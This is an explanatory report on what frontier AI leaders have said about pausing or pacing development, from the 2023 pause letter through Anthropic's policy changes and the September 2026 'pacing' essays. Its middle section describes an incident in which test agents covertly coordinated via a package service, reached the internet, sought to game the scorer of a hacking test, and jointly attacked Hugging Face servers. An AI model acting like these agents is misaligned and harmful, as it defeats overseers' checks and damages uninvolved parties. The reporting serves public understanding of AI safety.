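# What the leaders of frontier AI companies have said about when they would pause development

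## What a promise to pause can mean, and how the question became urgent in 2026

The leaders of the few companies that train the most capable AI systems have warned for years that these systems could do great harm. In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training their strongest models for six months. Since then, the leaders have often said whether, when and with whom they would slow down or stop. Their answers differ, and some have changed a good deal.

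A company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached is usually called a frontier company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 when its founders left OpenAI (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, another founder, is its chief science officer. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the main speakers are Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Mustafa Suleyman leads Microsoft AI, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook.

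Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg are two of the founders of Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive until 5 August 2026. He then became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis's statements about slowing down since that date therefore come from someone who no longer manages the work that would slow.

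Many of the statements depend on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A promise to slow down "near AGI" therefore means different things under different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with less and less human work. Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

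### Pausing, holding back and pacing

A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition holds. Pausing a release is a much weaker step. The company finishes the model and may use it internally every day, including to build the next one, but does not release it to customers. Pacing, the word Amodei and Altman have used since September 2026, means slowing the improvement of capabilities while training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay addressed to the whole industry, Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

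A company can pause one of these steps while continuing another. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. Eight days after that report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it presented as a generational leap.

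A pause can also be either unilateral, where one firm stops whatever its rivals do, or coordinated, where several firms or countries stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory, in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. Every AI company might likewise prefer that all of them slow down, and still lose customers, staff and influence if it slows down alone.

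A leader can also offer to stop if the others stop. One company can make this offer alone, but it takes effect only if others act. If every company makes the same offer, all of them can keep training at full speed without breaking a promise. For a pause to begin, someone has to stop first or name a date, and each company has to be able to check that the others have stopped, which is called verification.

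### The six parts of a conditional statement

A conditional statement is a public statement that a company or its leader would pause or slow down if some condition held. For example, suppose an invented company, Larkfield, publishes this one: "If one of our models copies itself to an outside computer during testing, we will stop training anything larger, provided our two closest competitors also stop, until an independent auditor confirms that we can prevent it."

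| Part | Question | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event or finding sets off the pause? | A model copies itself to an outside computer during a test |
| Action | What does the company do? | It stops training |
| Scope | Which models and which work? | Only models larger than the one in the test; existing products stay on sale |
| Who else must join | Does the promise depend on others? | Yes, on the two closest competitors |
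| Who judges | Who decides whether the conditions hold? | An auditor at the end; nobody named at the start |
| What ends the pause | When may work resume? | When the auditor confirms that Larkfield can prevent the copying |

This promise is more complete than most, but it still has gaps. Larkfield runs the tests, so it can avoid the trigger by not testing for it. The promise only rules out "larger" models, so Larkfield could still use better training methods to make a model of the same size far more capable. And if one competitor refuses, Larkfield doesn't have to pause, even if its model has just copied itself to somebody else's machine. Without its last four parts, the promise would be something like "we would stop if it became dangerous", which commits the speaker to very little, since the speaker also decides what counts as dangerous.

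Precise commitments to pause exist on a small scale. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe safety alerts to pause the activity in question unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This commitment specifies what triggers a pause, what must stop and who decides, and it does not require rivals to agree. But it covers only one training run or test, far less than a company's whole research programme.

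### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

That rule resulted from an event in July 2026 that changed the debate more than any argument had. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by themselves, and placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The test, ExploitGym, required an agent to attack a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof of success. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer.

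OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. OpenAI hosted an internal service from which sandboxed models could install software packages. During training runs, agents began using the service as a message board, leaving files there that other agents could read. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant those signs were. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, but testing resumed and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

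Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours of the new board's first message, agents had found a general way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. Some had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it.

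This was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning for joining an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had assigned Hugging Face as a target. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A few agents declined and described the intrusion as unethical in their reasoning. The attack would not have helped the agents cheat, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

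Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. The company made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI's account gives some grounds for thinking that ordinary diligence would have been enough to prevent the breach without a slowdown in development. The agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. In a later test, adding the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that monitoring software of the kind it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But these findings are OpenAI's alone. The outside researchers had almost no data from outside the week of 7 to 13 July, and their agreement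 with the company excluded any judgement on its safeguards or planned remedies.

Amodei drew a harsher lesson. He said that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. The two readings are fairly compatible, since OpenAI had most of the right tools but had not applied them to these tests, which is the kind of lapse one would expect from a company in a hurry.

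The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a promise to hold back dangerous models from the public would not have covered it.

### From the July statement to Coxon's resignation

Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards. Then on 28 July, employees across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 listed signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They said companies and countries were under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing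 would need. The tools would be for use "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the signatories did not ask anyone to use them yet.

In August OpenAI said that it would slow work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, but it still released the model on 3 September. On 6 September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a step towards AI that does AI research. The same day Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Two days later OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

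That Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that some of the people building AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already pressing for a pause, said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

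Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but this departure was harder to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are meant to make the companies' products look all-powerful, and Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt. Coxon's charge about the companies' priorities is one insider's judgement of their motives. Hubinger's admission is better evidence, because he is responsible for the work and the admission reflects badly on his employer.

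The US government was moving away from a pause. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not.

### 12 September 2026

Four days after the resignation, on a Saturday, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events, in US Eastern time:

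- 10 a.m.: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", a 3,800-word essay in which he calls for slower improvement of AI models and proposes steps for one company, for the democracies and for the world.
- About 11 a.m.: Musk quotes the essay on X and adds, "Dario is right."
- 12.30 p.m.: Altman writes, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- 7 p.m.: Hassabis writes that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details need working through.

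Nothing like this had happened before among companies that compete for the same customers and researchers, and in some cases have feuded for years. Still, agreeing with an essay commits a leader to little. Musk's three words specify none of the six parts of a conditional statement, and Hassabis endorsed a direction but left the details open. Altman went further by also promising to let in outside evaluators, as Amodei had done that morning (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). These embedded evaluators are safety assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Their role partly settles who judges, but not how much development would slow.

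Critics quickly suspected self-interest. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to start slowing down at once, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the day's announcements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies being regulated. Sacks opposed a slowdown, but he had found the weak point in the day's declarations, which was that both companies could slow down without anyone's permission and neither had said it would do so alone.

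## How AI companies answered the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, three and a half years before Sacks issued his dare, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the most capable model then available, about two weeks earlier. None of the leading companies agreed to pause, and the reasons their leaders gave have recurred in most later arguments about slowing down.

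### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

Companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems, so the request covered less than its critics sometimes implied. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and independent experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, lawmakers would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, develop watermarks for AI-generated material and make companies liable for harm.

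The letter was clear about two of the six parts of a conditional statement, the action and who had to join. It needed no trigger, because the signatories thought the time to stop had already come. It was less clear about the other parts. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the text did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify the pause. The letter also set a minimum of "at least" six months without saying what would allow training to resume.

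### Who signed and who did not

The letter had more than 1,000 signatures when it became public and now has 31,810. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it. Three signatories ran technology companies with a direct interest in AI: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion; Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small AI lab; and Elon Musk, who had launched xAI by July (Fortune, 2023). None of the three was then training a model close to GPT-4's level, so the pause would have affected them little.

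Altman, Hassabis and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who could have carried out the pause, did not sign the letter. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Altman's name briefly appeared on the list, but *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’* (Narayan, Hu and colleagues) reported that the institute had told Reuters he had not signed. The institute later explained that the letter had leaked before its planned release and that pranksters had added false names. On the eve of publication, Perrigo found three DeepMind employees on the list and none from OpenAI, though *Time* could not confirm that every signature was genuine.

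### The sentence from OpenAI

The institute supported its call for a pause by quoting *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post of 24 February 2023 in which Altman set out OpenAI's approach. Altman wrote that "at some point" developers might need an outside review before they trained their next systems, and that the leading ones might have to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" (the amount of calculation used in training) for new models. The letter quoted the whole sentence and added, "We agree. That point is now."

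This was a clever move, because OpenAI had conceded the principle and left only the date open. To refuse, OpenAI would have to explain why March 2023 was too early, but its post named no capability, quantity of compute or safety finding that would show the time had come. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the post to a statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

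Still, the words "we agree" in the letter overstated the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had written about limiting how fast compute grows, which is close to what Altman now calls pacing, while the letter called for a halt.

Elsewhere in the post, Altman wrote that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", if only to give society time to adapt. He also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. But he defended releasing increasingly powerful models along the way, so that the world could adjust gradually.

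It even contained an argument for hurrying, which Lovely later examined in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. The argument is that if developers reach AGI early, they will have less unused computing power, so the last steps towards superintelligence will take longer and leave more time for safety work. On this view a pause could backfire, because chips would accumulate while training was stopped and a lab could use them all at once afterwards. The argument only works if the supply of chips does not grow quickly anyway, and Lovely objected that Altman went on to seek a huge expansion of it.

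### The companies' replies

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google said little in the first days. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to AI safety and sent a link to an earlier company blog post. The spokesperson neither accepted the pause nor gave a reason for refusing it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, openly opposed the pause.

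Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, responded to the letter on the podcast *Hard Fork* on 31 March. The hosts asked why he could not just email Google's engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai replied. He added that there was no effective way to pause without governments. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) also reports that Pichai thought the spirit of the letter was good and that AI needed regulation.

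The letter asked for a joint pause, with a government moratorium if the companies failed to agree, so Pichai's worry about Google stopping alone, though reasonable, did not apply to what it proposed. Someone who thought that only governments could make a pause work had grounds to support the moratorium, but Pichai did not support it.

Altman replied on 13 April, speaking by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed that safety standards had to rise as capabilities did, but said the letter was not "the optimal way to address it", according to Gizmodo.

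Altman also complained that the letter left out the safety issues raised by other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. OpenAI had recently connected ChatGPT to the services of about a dozen companies so that it could order groceries or book flights, and a pause on training new models would not have covered those connections.

The fullest answer came at a Senate hearing on 16 May, where Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman directly about a pause of six months or longer. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman calls the frame of the letter wrong. What mattered were audits, safety standards that a model must pass before training, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Altman preferred these to a "calendar-clock pause" and then went further:

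- OpenAI expected that there would be times when it found something it did not understand and would "really need to take a pause".
- It had not reached such a point, and saw no reason not to train a new model.

The first of these statements was conditional, and in one respect it went further than most later ones, because it did not depend on what rivals did. But the condition was "something that we don't understand", which even in 2023 described much of how large models work. OpenAI alone would decide which gaps in understanding were serious enough to justify a pause.

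Two weeks later Altman, Hassabis and Daniela Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, argued that the statement's lack of detail was a large part of its appeal, since it asked the leaders to do nothing that would limit their options. That is probably too cynical about people who had voiced such fears for years. Still, none of the three had signed the March letter, which asked for a pause.

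### Was OpenAI already pausing?

Altman had another answer to the letter, which was that OpenAI was not doing the thing it was being asked to stop. An earlier version had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 was in training, Altman said at MIT. Altman's statements over the rest of the year ran as follows:

- **13 April:** OpenAI is not training GPT-5 and will not "for some time".
- **16 May:** "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5", and OpenAI has no plans to do so in the next six months.
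- **June:** the model is "nowhere close", a remark in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.
- **13 November:** OpenAI is working on GPT-5, and hopes to raise more money from Microsoft to support its development.

The last of these comes from an interview with the *Financial Times*, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) summarised. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* noticed that the interview came three days short of six months after the hearing.

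That does not show that Altman misled the senators. "Working on" a model can mean planning it, collecting data or running small experiments, and Altman had ruled out only training. His May statement was also about plans, which can change. Because he made it under oath, it is fairly good evidence of what OpenAI intended at the time.

OpenAI's schedule for GPT-5 is poor evidence of a pause. A company pauses when it holds back work that it would otherwise do, and nothing suggests that OpenAI would have started GPT-5 sooner without the letter. It had only just released GPT-4. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported that Altman gave a technical reason at MIT for not simply building something bigger. He said the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. At the Senate hearing, Altman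 rejected the case for pausing in the same answer in which he disclosed the schedule.

Altman's statement was also narrower than the letter, which covered every system more powerful than GPT-4. The statement covered only "what will be GPT-5", and OpenAI chooses its models' names, so it could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 under another name without contradicting the statement. Altman offered no outside check and did not promise to tell anyone when training began.

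Altman also told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. The wait was useful if OpenAI spent it on testing, but it delayed release, and the letter asked for a pause in training.

### The objections, and how the signatories answered them

Critics often objected that the letter's threshold for a pause was unclear. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", according to The Star's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could therefore apply to all training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.

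A compute threshold is workable for a regulator, who can pick a number. It was less useful to companies in March 2023 because OpenAI had kept secret how much computation GPT-4 took, so its rivals could not have known whether they were above the threshold. It would also not have covered the tools and connections that Altman was worried about, which can make a model more dangerous without a new training run.

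Altman's other main objection was about what would happen when the six months ended. "Do we pause for another six?" he asked the senators. The letter did have a plan for the pause, which was to develop shared safety protocols. At the hearing, Hawley asked Christina Montgomery of IBM whether a pause wouldn't help people develop such standards, but she doubted that a pause was practical.

Yet the institute admitted that the work it had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It defended the proposal by saying it could build political will, and gave the example of UNESCO, which had used the letter to press governments on AI ethics. That makes the six months sound more like a way to start a discussion than enough time to finish the work, and it doesn't answer Altman's question.

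A pause would have been hard to enforce. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who ran Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He thought only governments could enforce it, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. At the hearing, Senator Cory Booker said "Nobody's pausing", and Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that the country's adversaries would keep going.

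The institute had two replies. First, it said that the pause concerned only the very largest training runs, by a small group of companies, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. It also believed that the companies would like to pause but felt they could not under competitive pressure, which a shared commitment would relieve. Second, it cited the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules before continuing.

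The precedent shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but it is a weaker guide to 2023, when the main actors were companies that had billions of dollars of investment and were competing for customers. The institute was probably right that countries well behind the United States could not catch up in six months. But the companies were more worried about each other, and OpenAI's lead over Google was not obviously longer than six months.

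Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, was a prominent signatory, but he also thought a pause was not realistic. He agreed with Booker on this at the Senate hearing, where he sat beside Altman, and said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He had signed to draw attention to the problems, and he mainly wanted to stop companies from deploying systems to 100 million people without outside review. His position was defensible, but it made the demand for a pause easier for the companies to set aside.

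Other critics, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that talk of future superintelligence fed the hype around AI and drew attention away from present harms. Narayanan suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. The institute answered that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported laws against present harms.

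### What the companies did during the six months

Between the letter's publication and late September 2023, when the six months ended, Google released PaLM 2, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. OpenAI let its paying subscribers connect ChatGPT to outside services. None of this clearly broke the letter's terms, because companies could still release and improve systems up to GPT-4's level, and none of the three new models was generally thought to exceed it.

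Training is the better test of whether companies paused, and Google kept training. In May, Pichai announced that the company was already training Gemini, its next model. Google presented the largest version in December and reported better scores than GPT-4's on most benchmarks. Pichai had praised the letter's spirit, but his company was training a model to beat GPT-4 during the six months the letter covered. OpenAI may well have trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 in that time, even though Altman had rejected the letter.

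## Anthropic: slow down together, but do not stop

In September 2023, as the six months proposed in the open letter ran out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. The policy was in one way bolder than the letter, because Anthropic pledged never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. No company had published a policy of this kind before, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI.

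Under the pledge, Anthropic would stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models, even if OpenAI and Google carried on. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026. By the end of that year, Amodei was again arguing for slower development, but now for the whole industry and preferably by law. He rejected a halt by Anthropic or the United States alone.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

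Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use. Kaplan was blunter, telling *TIME* that with AI advancing so rapidly, Anthropic didn't feel it made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to the extract from *TIME*'s report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic now promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only in narrower circumstances than before.

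A promise to match competitors is much weaker than a promise to be safe, because Anthropic can match its competitors with poor safeguards if theirs are also poor.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument against pausing alone. If one careful company paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if it had kept going. This is a better argument than not wanting to fall behind, which is how Kaplan's remark could be read.

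This may be true, depending on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more to make other companies careful than to make them hurry. But the argument applied in September 2023 as much as in 2026. Anthropic already had strong competitors then, none of which had promised to pause, and it made its pledge anyway.

However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The pledge therefore depended on what rivals did, but most people who heard about it would not have known that.

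Outside opinion was fairly forgiving. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* included the view that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy and that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise. Both judgements seem right. They also give a reason to scrutinize Anthropic's later promises, since its most demanding one lasted about two and a half years.

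### From blocking dangerous models to slowing all of them

In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that AI could do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. He was not asking for a slowdown at that point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he called the passage ahead "both turbulent and inevitable", and calling it inevitable left little room for stopping.

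In early June, Anthropic said a real pause would require several major AI companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) made this sound like a demand, but nobody was close to meeting those conditions.

A few days later Amodei made a more limited request. He wanted the US government to require tests of advanced models for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research and development, and to be able to block models that proved dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He added that the government might need stronger powers later if AI became more of a threat. Under this plan most models would pass, and progress would continue as fast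 as the companies could manage. In September he went further and called for the overall pace of progress to slow.

### The September essay

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. He warns that this process, if left unchecked, could outrun companies' ability to understand and control the results, so they should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

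His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The two reasons are stronger together. The attack showed that agents could cooperate on a harmful task that nobody had given them, and faster progress leaves less time to fix this before the agents become much more capable. The botnet forecast is weaker because Amodei presents it as a worry and gives no basis for it, and because OpenAI's later test suggested that ordinary product safeguards would have made such attacks far rarer. A company that removes those safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did, would still be exposed to such attacks.

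Amodei sounded calmer on CBS that weekend. He said he had not fully grasped what exponential growth would feel like once it arrived, and that the curve was now visibly bending upwards. "It doesn't mean we need to panic today," he said, according to The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026). He proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they had. He was not calling for a pause, despite the article's headline.

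The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company takes in a team of them on a lasting basis. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge the alignment of finished models and of the training process.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
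3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to make other companies match it. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators' access was to be permanent.

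Development would slow only in the two steps that need other companies or governments, but starting with evaluators was reasonable. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and nobody will trust a shared limit if each company reports its own pace.

Evaluators also need some power and independence. Dave Karpf, a scholar who studies the writings of technology executives, doubted they would have either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it took "a back seat" to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily.

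Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Karpf argued that they would not be independent if Anthropic or its funders paid them well, but would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earned. Karpf thought the likely result was closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

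Amodei had already answered part of this by asking governments to make evaluators compulsory. A law would not solve the problem of pay and careers, however, because banks hire their former supervisors too. Karpf's sharpest charge was that all the proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. The history of the 2023 pledge supports the second claim.

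### What the extra time is for

In the same essay, Amodei writes that the idea of pausing in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, manipulation, cheating or hacking, so researchers had few examples of these faults to study. He compares trying to study them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

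Current models show these faults, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident are a good example, since no model available in March 2023 could have produced them.

Amodei concludes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants AI to be used. If the companies slowed down together, none would have to give up its commercial position, and the United States could keep its lead.

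According to this argument, the value of a delay depends on when it happens. If it comes too early, researchers have nothing realistic to study, and if it comes too late, the models are too dangerous to study safely. Amodei thinks that the period in between has begun, and that a month of delay is now worth far more than it was in 2023.

Amodei is probably right about alignment experiments. His argument is weaker for 2023 as a whole, because the open letter proposed using the pause to set up protocols, audits and regulators, none of which required a model that could hack. In November 2026 Amodei himself asked legislators for mandatory tests, audits and a qualified agency. Six months would not have been enough to create these, but work begun in 2023 would have been three years further along.

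The comparison with bacteria is also a problem for Amodei's own plan. If the models of 2023 were too simple for anyone to learn much from them about the models of 2026, the same may be true of the models of 2026 and superintelligence. A developer could use this reasoning to put off slowing down in any year, because there will always be more to learn from next year's models. To avoid this, Amodei has to assume that the faults of today's models are similar enough to those of much stronger systems that fixing today's faults will help fix the later ones.

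### Would the safety work be good enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI news, rejects that assumption. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice. But he considers even the best of Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligence it is racing to build, so more time spent on them would not be enough.

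This reflects a disagreement about what kind of problem alignment is. If it resembles aviation safety, where engineers find faults, fix them and apply the lessons to the next aircraft, an extra year is very valuable. But methods that work on systems weaker than their makers may stop working on much stronger ones, in which case a year of practice on the weaker systems could mostly create false confidence. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is consistent with either view. Amodei can take it as a reason to seek more time, while Mowshowitz can answer that someone without a plan cannot know that a year or two will be enough.

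The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is the wrong response. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he pictures a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's September essay amounted to a proposal to slow down to about 50, when the driver ought to stop the car.

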